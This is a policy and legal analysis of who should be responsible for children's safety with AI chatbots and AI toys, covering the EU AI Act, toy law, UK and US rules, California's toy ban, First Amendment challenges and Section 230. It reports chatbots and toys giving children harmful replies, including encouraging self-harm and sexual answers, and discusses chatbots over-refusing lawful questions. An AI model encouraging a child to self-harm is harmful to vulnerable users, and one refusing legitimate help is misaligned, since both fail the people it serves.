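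The developer has the fewest duties under the Act when an app maker modifies an open-weight model. The developer does not have to prepare documentation for app makers or regulators if the licence is free and open, the developer makes no money from the model, and the model has no systemic risk. It must still have a copyright policy and summarise its training data. A developer of an advanced open-weight model gets no exemption and must assess the model's risks. The app maker remains responsible for its app under Articles 5 and 50, but it would rarely become the model's provider, no matter how many safeguards it removed. The developer could forbid dangerous uses in its licence, because the European Commission allows proportionate safety restrictions without loss of the exemption. A ban on use in companion apps for children might qualify.

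### Uses the developer cannot foresee

The main objection to this view is that a developer cannot foresee every use of its model. Thousands of companies may build on it, and most will never describe their plans in detail. A reply that is harmful in one product may be valuable in another. A novelist may need a character who despairs, and a charity that trains helpline volunteers may want a chatbot that plays a suicidal caller convincingly. Making the model safe for a ten-year-old in every setting would make it worse for both. On this argument, the duty should fall on the app maker because only the app maker knows who the users are and what they need.

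The objection is persuasive against a duty to prevent all harm, but much less so against a duty to prepare for foreseeable harm. Developers know that unhappy children confide in chatbots, so they can foresee harm from those conversations. The EU's ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material is an example of how to write the narrower duty. It applies only to foreseeable and reproducible results, takes account of foreseeable misuse and calls for reasonable safeguards. A similar rule could require a developer to test whether its model encourages self-harm in conversations with children and to correct any problems it finds, without making the developer responsible for an app it had no reason to expect.

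Safeguards meant for children could still hinder the novelist and the helpline charity. One solution is for the developer to offer a restricted setting, similar to ChatGPT for Teens, that app makers would have to switch on in products children are likely to use. Some safeguards would then be built into the model for everyone and others would apply only in the children's setting. The law would need to specify which company must make sure the setting is on.

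Developers might respond to a stricter duty by forbidding children's products altogether, as Google does. That would cost developers little, but it could deprive children of a good reading tutor, and PIRG's findings suggest that some toy makers would ignore the ban. Preparing the model for children seems better than relying on a ban. Testing would be needed to show how well safety training works when an app maker adds its own instructions.

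A children's setting would also depend on information that only the app maker holds. App makers can share this information, as Snap did when it told OpenAI which My AI users were aged 13 to 17. But the AI Act does not require an app maker to tell the developer a user's age, or require the developer to do anything differently when it learns that the user is a child.

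## The view that AI toys and chatbots should pass safety checks before sale

Some campaigners and politicians want to keep AI toys and chatbots off the market until someone has shown that they are safe. None of the duties described so far requires a company to convince an outsider that its chatbot is suitable for children before launch. Even Adam's Law, which requires a risk assessment before release, lets the operator do the assessment alone.

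In Britain, the demand has centred on toys. A letter from 52 MPs and peers, led by Baroness Finlay of Llandaff, reached 10 Downing Street on 20 November 2026. The signatories asked the Business Secretary to use his existing powers to stop sales of AI chatbot toys to children until the toys are proven safe (Mortimer, 2026, *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*). Three days later, more than 150 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys (Verghese, 2026, *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop*).

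The UK government was already investigating a plush bunny, marketed for toddlers, that had given sexual answers to a tester posing as a young child. Campaigners say it disappeared from sale for only about 48 hours. They also found at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing, according to *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026). The toys may have been tested, but a parent in a shop has no way to find out.

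### An air fryer or a medicine

Baroness Kidron, the peer who founded the 5Rights Foundation, compares chatbots with air fryers, which companies must make safe before selling. The Conservative MP David Davis compares chatbots with medicines. Both comparisons support checks before sale, but the law treats air fryers and medicines very differently.

Under *self-declaration*, the maker of an air fryer tests it against published standards, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration that the product complies and puts a mark on it. Officials normally see the file only if they ask for it later. A drug company needs a *licence*, so it must send its trial results to a regulator, which weighs the benefits against the harms and can refuse. The regulator must also approve significant changes afterwards.

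Self-declaration is cheap and quick, but its value depends on the standard the maker declares against. The established toy standards do not cover what a toy may say, so even an honest declaration could mean very little. A regulator granting licences could judge each toy on its evidence without waiting for a standard, but it would need expert staff and some idea of what counts as success. A drug trial can measure whether patients recover, but it is much less clear what a talking bear should achieve. Licensing costs would also fall hardest on small toy makers.

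Toy law in the EU and the US also uses an intermediate method, in which an independent laboratory examines a sample before sale. Two Cambridge researchers, Jenny Gibson and Emily Goodacre, spent a year studying how children under five play with AI toys. According to CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), they concluded that the toys could support language but were not designed with children's psychological safety in mind. They propose a safety kitemark and limits on toys that affirm friendship with a child, among other measures. They would also give toy makers access to AI models only if the makers follow their recommendations, according to MLex's *AI toys need regulation, new safety kitemarks, systemic impact study urges* (2026).

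In a survey by BSI, the British standards body, 91% of parents said that a recognised safety mark for AI toys would be important. BSI sells certification, including the Kitemark, so it has an interest in the result, and few parents would say in a survey that they did not want a safety mark.

### Whether toy law covers conversation

The EU's new toy law, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), comes closest to treating a conversation as a hazard. It covers products intended for play by children under 14, even if they have other uses. Its general requirement is that toys must not endanger health or safety when children use them as intended or in a foreseeable way. It also sets particular requirements on physical and mechanical properties, flammability, chemicals, electricity, hygiene and radioactivity.

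A bear that encouraged the ten-year-old girl to hurt herself could meet every particular requirement, though whether it met the general one is arguable. The regulation defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm". Under one recital, manufacturers should consider risks to mental health from digitally connected toys where appropriate. Another recital leaves the hazards of AI to the AI Act, so the regulation sets no particular requirements for them. Manufacturers therefore have no guidance on how much risk to a child's mental health is acceptable.

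The binding text on the manufacturer's safety assessment is also narrower than the recital. It lists the physical and chemical hazards that every assessment must cover, and mental health is not among them. For toys that fall under the AI Act, manufacturers must take account of the particular vulnerabilities of children using the toy "as intended". That covers a lonely child who confides in a bear sold as her best friend, but it may not cover a child who asks the bear where to find matches.

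The general requirement still matters in practice because authorities can act against a toy that presents a risk even if it meets all the particular requirements. Online marketplaces must treat such a toy as a dangerous product, which would give campaigners a stronger argument against Amazon and eBay than they could make in an open letter. In exceptional cases, the European Commission can act against a whole category of toys.

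The regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026, but most of it will apply only from 1 August 2030, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Until then, toys must comply with a 2009 directive, which also forbids toys that endanger children's health but was written before toys could hold a conversation.

### Britain's rules for tangible products

Great Britain's Toys (Safety) Regulations 2011 come from the same 2009 directive, as BRC's *OPSS call for evidence* explains. They already require a toy to be safe before it goes on sale. In Parallel Parliament's *Toys and Games* (2025), the minister Kate Dearden restated that rule and admitted that non-compliant toys still reach British buyers.

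The letter from MPs and peers therefore has a legal basis, if a harmful conversation can make a toy unsafe. There is a good argument that it can, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987, under which ministers have long been able to ban unsafe goods, counts impairment of a person's mental condition as an injury. A minister could act against the bunny on the evidence of its replies. A ban on every AI toy until its maker proves it safe would be harder to justify, since it presumes that toys nobody has examined are dangerous.

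The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 gives ministers a new power to write product rules, which they intend to use for a wider overhaul. The act defines a product as a tangible item. In Parallel Parliament's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill [HL] Debate* (2024), the Conservative peer Lord Holmes proposed adding products that rely on software or AI to the definition. He later complained in *Amendment 10* that the bill was "completely absent of AI". Ministers can set rules under the act for a talking bear, presumably including rules about the software that makes it talk, but not for a companion app, because it isn't tangible.

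In December 2025 the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra promised that a review of the toy regulations would consider AI. In a call for evidence that closed on 6 October 2026, the product safety regulator asked about changing risks to consumers, including from AI, and about the costs and benefits of following the EU, according to SCL's *UK government calls for evidence over toy safety reforms*. The EU regulation will apply in Northern Ireland in any case, according to Business Wales' *Toys safety regulations*, so shops there may eventually have to meet a stricter rule than shops in Great Britain.

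### The American position

American law already requires every toy for children aged 12 or under to be tested by an independent laboratory accepted by the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal regulator. The American manufacturer or the importer must then certify the toy. The main standard, ASTM F963, covers physical hazards such as small parts, magnets, batteries, noise and toxic materials. Its 2023 edition, mandatory since April 2024, has no test that involves talking to the toy.

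The commission's powers concern the risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. The girl's injury would qualify, but a toddler's growing dependence on a talking bear probably would not. The commission left privacy and data security out of its 2018 hearing on internet-connected products.

In January 2026 three Democratic senators, Amy Klobuchar, Maria Cantwell and Edward Markey, asked the commission how it would protect children from AI toys. According to *Klobuchar, Cantwell, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys* (Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar), they wanted manufacturers to reduce the risks "before marketing toys to young children". Retail Consumer Products Law's *Playtime with AI* (2026) lists their concerns, which included harm to creativity and to children's understanding of healthy relationships. These concerns are serious, but they differ greatly from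 the injuries the commission was set up to prevent.

A month earlier, Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had written to six companies, including Mattel, Miko and FoloToy (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Press Toy Makers on AI-Powered Toys*, 2025). They asked whether any independent tester had checked the toys for harmful or manipulative conversations, and requested the results. The senators could not get such results through federal toy rules.

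California has gone further by temporarily banning toys that include a companion chatbot. SB 867, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, prohibits anyone from making or selling them from 1 January 2027 until 1 January 2031. The toys therefore remain legal through Christmas 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), the law defines a toy as a physical product for use in play by children under 16. People harmed by a violation can sue on the same terms as under SB 243, the state's first chatbot law.

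The bill passed its final Senate vote 39 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1. Its author, Senator Steve Padilla, said in his office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* that it "hits the pause button" while the state works out the right protections. The ban binds shops as well as manufacturers, and an analysis for the California Legislature lists the California Retailers Association among the bill's opponents.

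A ban spares the state from deciding what a safe conversation is. But the act does not direct anyone to write standards during the ban, so that question could still be unanswered in 2031. The act also uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so it may not cover simple question-and-answer toys. And the ban depends on the chatbot's physical form. From January, a company will not be able to sell a 13-year-old's parents a bear containing a companion chatbot, but the child will be able to talk to the same chatbot on her phone.

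| Place | Who certifies a toy | Independent check before sale | Does it cover conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU until August 2030 | Manufacturer | Only where standards do not cover the toy or the maker has not fully applied them | Arguably, under the general health requirement |
| EU from August 2030 | Manufacturer | Same | Arguably, with mental health mentioned in a recital |
| Great Britain | Manufacturer | Same | Arguably, under the general health requirement |
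| United States | American manufacturer or importer | Yes, for ages 12 and under | No |
| California, 2027 to 2030 | Nobody, since sale is banned | Not applicable | Bans toys with companion chatbots |

### When the AI Act treats a toy as high-risk

The EU toy regulation leaves AI hazards to the AI Act, but the AI Act's strict rules apply only to high-risk systems. A toy's AI becomes high-risk if it passes three tests:

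1. The product falls under one of the product laws that the AI Act lists. Toy safety law is on the list.
2. The AI is a safety component of the toy, or is itself the product. A safety component either performs a safety function or could endanger people's health or safety if it failed.
3. Toy safety law requires an independent body to assess the toy before sale.

The second test is harder to apply than it looks because the definition covers components whose failure is dangerous as well as those with a safety function. A manufacturer can say that a chatbot in a talking toy bear has no safety function because it is there for play, but a reply that encourages self-harm is a dangerous failure. The manufacturer's case is even weaker for an AI filter that blocks harmful replies, because the filter's only purpose is safety.

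Many toys do not meet the third test, because a manufacturer can assess its own toy if it has applied recognised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements identified in its safety assessment. Otherwise it must submit the toy to an independent body. The result may therefore depend on what the manufacturer writes in its own assessment. Suppose one company sells a talking bear and lists harmful conversation as a hazard. No recognised toy standard covers conversation, so the company needs an independent examination, and its AI may become high-risk. A competitor selling a nearly identical bear lists only small parts and batteries, applies the standards for those and does its own assessment, so it faces lighter rules despite being less careful.

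Lawmakers seem to have foreseen part of this problem. Under a recital to the toy regulation, a manufacturer's choice to avoid independent assessment by applying standards should not change a toy's high-risk status. Read broadly, this makes any toy with an AI safety component high-risk, however the manufacturer assesses it. Read narrowly, it covers only toys that already needed independent assessment, and a recital cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain. The broad reading protects children better and fits the decision to leave AI hazards to the AI Act, but a manufacturer could reasonably contest it until the Commission or a court settles the question.

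High-risk status would matter to the girl's family because the toy maker would have to meet the Act's rules on harm to under-18s and on agreements with suppliers. For toys, those rules will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Until then, a toy maker has only the duties that the Act places on any app maker.

### What a toy maker can certify

The EU regulation makes the manufacturer alone responsible for assessing a toy. A company that sells another company's toy under its own name counts as the manufacturer. An importer must check that the assessment and paperwork exist and keep non-compliant toys off the market. A shop must check for the required marking and warnings. In the US, an importer has to issue the certificate itself, even if the toy is made abroad and its AI model runs in a US data centre.

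The model's developer has none of these roles. Toy law treats it as just a supplier, like a company that supplies the stuffing. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, criticises this kind of arrangement across AI law, arguing that developers can too easily pass liability to companies that are less able to identify risks or prevent harm.

A model is also much harder to certify than a toy bear. If one bear's eye stays on when a laboratory pulls it, the eyes of other bears from the same production line probably will too, but a model can give different replies to the same question. Even if a toy maker runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no harmful reply, the true rate could be as high as 3 divided by 3,000, or one conversation in 1,000, by a standard statistical rule at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 children who each talk to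 the toy five times a day could have up to 50 harmful conversations daily. This estimate assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, and adult testers may not talk like four-year-olds.

The certificate also describes the model only as it was on the day of the test. A toy that calls a developer's model through an API may later get a different model, even though the toy looks the same. Under the EU regulation, a modification after sale, including a digital one, counts as substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. Whoever makes such a change and supplies the modified toy takes on the manufacturer's duties.

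This probably does not bind a developer whose update makes the bear less safe, because the developer never supplies the toy. A toy maker that knows its supplier updates models regularly may also have foreseen the change, even if it did not know what the change would do. The toy maker therefore keeps the duties. It must update its safety assessment when it has new information, and the toy must remain safe for as long as children can be expected to use it. But toy law does not require the developer to warn the toy maker that a new model is coming.

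Toy makers can reduce the risk that a model changes after they test it. Some developers let customers stay on a particular version, although they eventually retire old ones. A toy maker could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, so that children talk to the same model it tested. It would then lose the developer's filters.

Medical device regulation offers another way to handle updates. Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration finalised in December 2024, makers of AI-based devices can get advance approval of a plan for future changes, including the tests that each update must pass. A similar scheme for toys could require the maker to run the same set of conversations with every new model and, if it did worse than the old one, keep the old model or switch the toy off. The certificate would then cover the maker's testing method rather than every future reply,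 which the maker cannot control.

### Chatbots with no physical form

The girl could have received the same reply from an app. Medical regulators already approve standalone software, and the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to assess them before sale, even when they are only software. Lawmakers could write a pre-sale check for chatbots, but Britain's new product safety power can't be used for one because it covers only tangible items.

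Baroness Kidron tried to fill this gap with amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill. Lord Clement-Jones, in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), described them as creating strict offences for supplying chatbots that produce harmful material, outlawing coercive design and making senior executives personally liable. An LBC opinion piece presented them as a way to make chatbots safe before they reach the market. The amendments were closer to the rules for air fryers than to those for medicines, because a company would have decided for itself when its product was ready and faced prosecution if it was wrong. The act as passed has a narrower offence and gives ministers a power over illegal AI content.

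Safety checks would be harder to enforce for chatbots than for toys, because chatbots do not pass through customs or come in a box that can carry a safety mark. An app store could refuse to list a companion app without a certificate, but a child could still open a chatbot in a web browser. Companies also update chatbots far more often than drug companies change a pill, so a regulator that had to approve every update would either delay improvements, including safety fixes, or approve them without much scrutiny.

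Pre-sale checks are also difficult to apply to general assistants, because most of their users are adults. Davis's comparison with medicines helps here, since regulators can approve a drug for adults but not for children. A developer could likewise launch a chatbot for adults without approval but need approval before admitting under-18s. This rule would not affect adults' access, but it would work only if the developer could tell which users were children.

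The case for checking before release is strongest for open-weight models, because a company can recall a toy or withdraw an app but cannot retrieve files that thousands of people have downloaded. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists pre-release safety evidence and safeguards for irreversible releases among the gaps in Britain's regulation of AI. The committee was mainly concerned with the most advanced models, but a toy maker may well choose a smaller one.

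## The view that these laws restrict speech, privacy and access

A duty to protect children can change a chatbot for all its users. Companies that must treat children differently have to find out which users are children, and those that fear penalties may block lawful answers or exclude teenagers. American civil liberties groups and technology companies have raised these objections for years, and judges have blocked several states' online safety laws on these grounds.

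### What the critics fear

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights non-profit, is campaigning against the GUARD Act, a federal bill from Senator Josh Hawley. The bill would bar under-18s from AI companions and make companies verify the age of every chatbot user. EFF expects companies to ask for a government ID, a credit record or biometric data such as a face scan. Because the bill requires repeat checks, companies would have to keep that data or collect it again, and hackers have breached firms that handle such data many times. *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights*, published by the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, adds that adults could no longer use a chatbot anonymously. Some might then decide not to ask about a drinking problem or a violent husband.

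Critics also expect companies to suppress lawful speech. A company may face a penalty if its chatbot gives a child a harmful reply but rarely if it refuses a useful one, so its safest course is to refuse too often. The chatbot might then refuse a girl who asks how to help a friend who cuts herself, because she uses many of the same words as a girl looking for encouragement to self-harm. FIRE, a free speech organisation, argues that choosing the words of a prompt is communication that the First Amendment protects. It objects to blanket age checks, rigid time limits and lockouts.

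Young people could also lose useful help. The Cato Institute, another libertarian think tank, gives online tutors and language practice as examples. EFF's *The GUARD Act Isn’t Targeting Dangerous AI—It’s Blocking Everyday Internet Use* (2026) describes a shop sending a teenager with a problem order to its customer service chatbot. The shop would have to verify her age or turn her away, and EFF expects many shops to do the latter. Companies do sometimes respond this way, as Character.AI did when it decided to exclude under-18s.

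The GUARD Act is much stricter than the laws that states have passed, so some of these objections do not apply to the state laws. Adam's Law, for example, lets teenagers use chatbots, exempts customer service bots and allows operators to apply its protections to all users instead of checking ages.

### How American courts test a law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. Judges first ask whether a law affects expression. If it does, they ask whether it is *content-based*, meaning it applies because of the topic or message. A content-based law faces *strict scrutiny*, under which judges presume it invalid unless the government proves that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral law faces *intermediate scrutiny*, which many laws pass and which requires the law to serve an important interest without restricting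 much more speech than necessary.

Trade associations usually bring *facial challenges*, which ask a court to block a law as a whole, often before it takes effect. The Supreme Court made these harder to win in Moody v. NetChoice (2024). The challenger must now establish the full range of activity the law regulates and show that its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its constitutional ones. A company can instead bring an *as-applied challenge*, which contests the law only as it applies to that company. Courts can also strike down a law as too vague if people of ordinary intelligence cannot tell what it forbids.

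### California's design code

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which the legislature passed unanimously in 2022, borrowed heavily from the British code. It covers businesses whose online services under-18s are likely to use, but exempts physical products, so it may not cover a toy such as a talking bear. The act required companies to assess and reduce risks to children, including the risk of seeing harmful material, and to estimate users' ages or give everyone the privacy protections meant for children. It restricted profiling and unnecessary data collection, and barred companies from using a child's data in ways they had reason to know were "materially detrimental" to a child's wellbeing. It also restricted *dark patterns*, designs that manipulate people's choices. The penalty was up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

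NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta, Snap and X, sued before the act took effect. In September 2023 Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked all of it. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the block on the risk assessments, which required companies to give opinions on which content might harm children and then act on those opinions. The court sent most of the rest back to Freeman because she had not done the analysis that Moody requires.

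In *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions*, the ACLU of Northern California welcomed the ruling because the law had "deputized private actors to censor", but added that privacy rules unrelated to content are often constitutional. The ICO also used a risk assessment as its tool in the Snap case, but an American state that wants to require one must now ensure that it doesn't call for judgements about content.

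Freeman blocked the whole act again in March 2025. She reasoned that the entire act was content-based because a company must examine its content to decide whether children are likely to use its service. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (12 March 2026), because a company can learn from audience figures alone that it has many young users. The act might therefore cover Lyft, Ticketmaster or Venmo for reasons unrelated to anything they publish, and NetChoice had not shown how many such businesses there were.

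The judges also lifted the block on the rule requiring companies to estimate users' ages. On its face, the rule does not restrict what anyone can see, and a company can avoid it by giving all users the protections meant for children. California had also offered evidence of ways to estimate age that need no extra data.

However, the judges found the limits on data use and dark patterns too vague. A company could not tell whether "materially detrimental" covered sleep loss, distraction or hurt feelings, and it might be liable for a single child's reaction. The judges accepted that "best interests of the child" is clear in a custody case, where a court studies one child's life, but a company would have to apply it to all children at once. The British code's first standard is the child's best interests, so an American state cannot safely copy the code verbatim.

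| Part of the Californian code | After March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Assessing and reducing risks, including harmful material | Blocked because it probably violates the First Amendment |
| Estimating ages or protecting everyone | Block lifted; the district court must reconsider |
| Limits on using children's data | Blocked as too vague |
| Limits on dark patterns | Blocked as too vague |
| Most other duties, such as high privacy by default | Block lifted; the district court must decide whether they can stand alone |

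NetChoice called the ruling a major victory because five of the six provisions it had challenged remained blocked, but four of those five are separate clauses on data use. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, emphasised in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that parts of the code could now take effect. Enforcement of those parts may still be delayed. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that California agreed not to enforce the act when the case last returned to the district court, and might do so again.

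### Age checks after Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

Texas requires pornographic websites to check that visitors are adults, using government ID or another method such as transaction records. The Supreme Court upheld the law in June 2025, holding that adults have "no First Amendment right to avoid age verification". It applied intermediate scrutiny because the law burdened adults incidentally in keeping children from material that is obscene for minors. Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice Sues Arkansas for Restrictive Social Media Laws* (2025) reported that the ruling was likely to prompt more age verification laws.

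The Paxton ruling gives a state a good argument for requiring age checks on a chatbot that offers sexual role-play. It helps much less with a general assistant, because children have a constitutional right to read most of what the assistant writes. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011, partly because a state cannot invent new categories of speech to keep from children. In its March ruling, the Ninth Circuit noted that Paxton had not addressed age estimation when access does not depend on the result.

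Lower courts have since divided over age restrictions outside pornography. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked a Texas law on app stores after an industry association and two students sued, and the state appealed the same day, according to the National Law Review. The students argued that the law violated minors' own right to free speech. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit upheld Ohio's law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology blog Techdirt, had feared that age restrictions would spread beyond pornography sites, and they see the Ohio ruling as part of that spread.

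### Redrafted codes in other states

Several states have tried to write design codes that avoid the problems with California's. EPIC says that the codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina do not use the terms the Ninth Circuit found vague. Holland & Knight warned that other states' codes do use these terms. Maryland's 2024 code, for example, refers to the best interests of children, although it defines the phrase by listing harms to avoid.

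Vermont's code, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, makes companies responsible for how their design and use of data affect minors. Under the code, the content of the media a minor views cannot establish emotional distress or compulsive use. This limit makes the code easier to defend in court, but it may be useless to the ten-year-old girl, who was harmed by what a chatbot wrote to her. Vermont could argue that the replies are part of the chatbot's design and not media that she viewed, but no court has settled that.

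NetChoice sued on 24 November. It argues that the code requires "proportionate" age assurance without defining it, which would push websites to collect sensitive data from everyone (Sugue, 2026, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*). NetChoice also says that the code bars websites from using information about a minor to tailor a service, so they could struggle to find and remove underage accounts. If that reading is right, a chatbot might not be able to give a ten-year-old gentler answers than an adult, which would defeat the purpose of the code.

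The state's Attorney General published rules in October, but in late November CCIA (2026), another technology trade association, was still asking for businesses to have more time to comply. EPIC's *NetChoice Destined to Lose New Lawsuits Against Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code* replies that NetChoice is misrepresenting neutral rules on data and design as limits on content.

### Applying the test to chatbot laws

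Companies have also begun to challenge AI laws under the First Amendment. In July 2026 xAI asked a court to block Minnesota's ban on technology that makes nude images of people, arguing that the ban punished "a large amount of innocuous and protected speech", according to MLex's *xAI seeks preliminary injunction against enforcement of Minnesota ban on 'nudification'* (2026). The company also sued over Colorado's 2024 AI act, with public support from NetChoice. Neither law is about children's chatbots, but a ruling that a model's output is protected speech would also affect the laws that are.

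The default settings in Adam's Law would probably survive a challenge more easily than its rules on behaviour, because the settings apply whatever the chatbot says, while most of the behaviour rules depend on its words. If courts treat a chatbot's replies as speech, a question also disputed in injury cases, those rules would probably face strict scrutiny. A facial challenge would also be easier than it was against the design code, because every service the act covers generates conversation, so a court would have no services like Lyft to consider.

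Preventing suicide is a compelling interest, and a duty to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to self-harm is fairly narrow. California would find it harder to defend the rule on flattery. A judge who thought "materially detrimental" was too vague may well think the same of a rule against praise that is disproportionate to the context.

### Section 230

Section 230 is a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. If a forum user encourages a girl to harm herself, she generally cannot sue the forum as though it had written the post. The law also overrides inconsistent state laws, so companies use it to challenge state regulation as well as to defend against injury suits.

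The protection covers information provided by *another* person or company, and the law treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider. When a chatbot encourages the girl, no other user wrote the reply, and the developer trained the model that did, so it is hard to see the developer as a mere host. A developer could argue that the reply only rearranges the model's training text or responds to the girl's prompt. That argument might work when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word, but it is weak when the model writes a new sentence. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written text falls outside the law's protection, though the Court did not decide the question.

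App makers may have a better argument than developers for protection under Section 230. A toy maker could say that the developer's model provided the reply and that the toy only delivered it. That would be plausible if the toy maker had given the model sensible instructions, but not if it had told the model always to agree with the child, because the toy maker would then have helped to create the reply. If courts accepted the argument, Section 230 would protect the company that dealt with the child, and the family would have to pursue the developer instead.

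### How far federal law displaces state rules

NetChoice argued that Section 230 and COPPA, the federal law on children's data, override California's design code. COPPA displaces inconsistent state rules. Freeman thought both arguments unlikely to succeed, partly because the parties had said little about them, so whether either law overrides the code remains open. COPPA is a weak basis for challenging chatbot laws because it does not regulate a chatbot's replies.

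Congress could override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. When the idea returned that November, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but in December 2025 President Trump signed one telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. However, the order told officials drafting a national framework not to propose overriding state protections for children.

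Children's safety has been the hardest part of AI law for the federal government to take over from the states, probably because both parties want to act on it. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists new chatbot laws in Republican-led Idaho and Nebraska and in Democratic-led Oregon and Washington. The Senate Commerce Committee also had several federal bills before it in August, and EFF objected to their wording that month in *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).

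### Replies to the critics

Supporters of these laws reply that regulating how a product works is different from regulating what anyone says. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit largely upheld California's limits on addictive social media feeds for minors. Johnson (2026) argues in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that such rulings can guide new legislation. Johnson advises Common Sense Media, which supported California's design code in court.

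Judges do not always accept the distinction. That December another federal court blocked an Arkansas law against platform features that companies know can cause harm, finding that it restricted too much protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). The distinction is even harder to draw for a chatbot, because the product is the text. Unlike a rule against late-night notifications, which concerns design, a rule against telling a child that she is worthless concerns words, even if the company follows it by changing the model's training.

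Privacy groups disagree about which rules go too far. EPIC (2026) endorsed Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban profiling minors, training chatbots on their data and using manipulative features to keep users engaged. But EFF included the same bill in its August letter of concerns.

A second reply draws on children's rights. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children rights to information, privacy and protection from harm, and governments must respect all three. This is an argument against both excluding every teenager from chatbots and leaving chatbots unregulated. It carries weight in Britain, where the convention shaped the design code. It has little legal force in the United States, which has not ratified the convention and whose Constitution mainly protects people from the government, not from companies.

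Supporters also point out that a company can protect children without identifying them if it gives every user the same protections. California's design code and Adam's Law both allow this, which in principle answers much of the privacy objection. But under Adam's Law, an adult on the children's settings would have to stop after two hours a day. The makers of ChatGPT or Gemini are unlikely to accept that, so they will check ages. A better law could give everyone the protections that barely restrict adults, such as crisis referrals and a ban on selling what users confide, and keep age-based limits for products that simulate relationships.

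### A general assistant and a talking bear

Most of these objections are much stronger for a general assistant than for an AI toy. A toy's maker can assume that its users are children and give them all the same protections without checking anyone's ID. Adults do not rely on the toy for anonymous advice, and filtering dark subjects out of its conversations does not stop a novelist from writing about them. A general assistant has millions of adult users, and a teenager may use it for chemistry, news and questions she cannot ask her parents.

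The objection about access has some force against California's four-year ban on toys with companion chatbots, since Cambridge researchers found that AI toys could support young children's language. But toddlers without these toys would still have books and people to talk to. The legal objections also apply to chatbots in toys, because a rule about what a toy may say still regulates content, and a vague rule is as unclear to a toy maker as it is to Google.

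The difference gives lawmakers a reason to write separate rules for the two products, and the companies behind general assistants a reason to ask for an exemption. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that leave out some of their key products. Exempting general assistants would avoid most of the burdens on adults, but children also confide in those assistants.

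## Who in the supply chain can prevent harm to a child

A legal duty protects a child only if the company that bears it can prevent the harm. Several companies might have stopped the reply that encouraged the ten-year-old girl to hurt herself, each at a different point and with different tools.

### What each company can control

The developer's training affects every product that uses the model, but it only makes a good reply more likely. The model generates text partly at random, and an app maker's instructions or a long conversation can change how likely a good reply is.

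The developer can also filter API traffic. A filter is usually a smaller model that scores each message for categories such as sexual content or self-harm and blocks anything above a threshold. The developer must set that threshold without knowing who the user is, and one strict enough for a ten-year-old would block many questions from a nurse. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), the app maker decides which safety settings its product needs, although Google may review apps that loosen them.

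Monitoring lets a developer look for patterns across all of an app maker's traffic, which might reveal a toy that keeps talking about sex even if each reply looks borderline on its own. Google keeps prompts and replies for a limited time to detect violations, and OpenAI told PIRG that it runs classifiers, or automated filters, to find misuse. But monitoring detects problems only after they occur. OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after PIRG reported what its bear would discuss.

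The app maker controls the instructions given to the model, the filters, how long a conversation lasts, what the product remembers and what parents can change. In a toy, it also chooses the software that turns speech into text, which can make mistakes before the model receives any input. When testers said "Hey Miko" to the Miko 3 robot, it sometimes transcribed this as "CS GO", the name of a shooting game for users aged 17 and over, and began to talk about the game.

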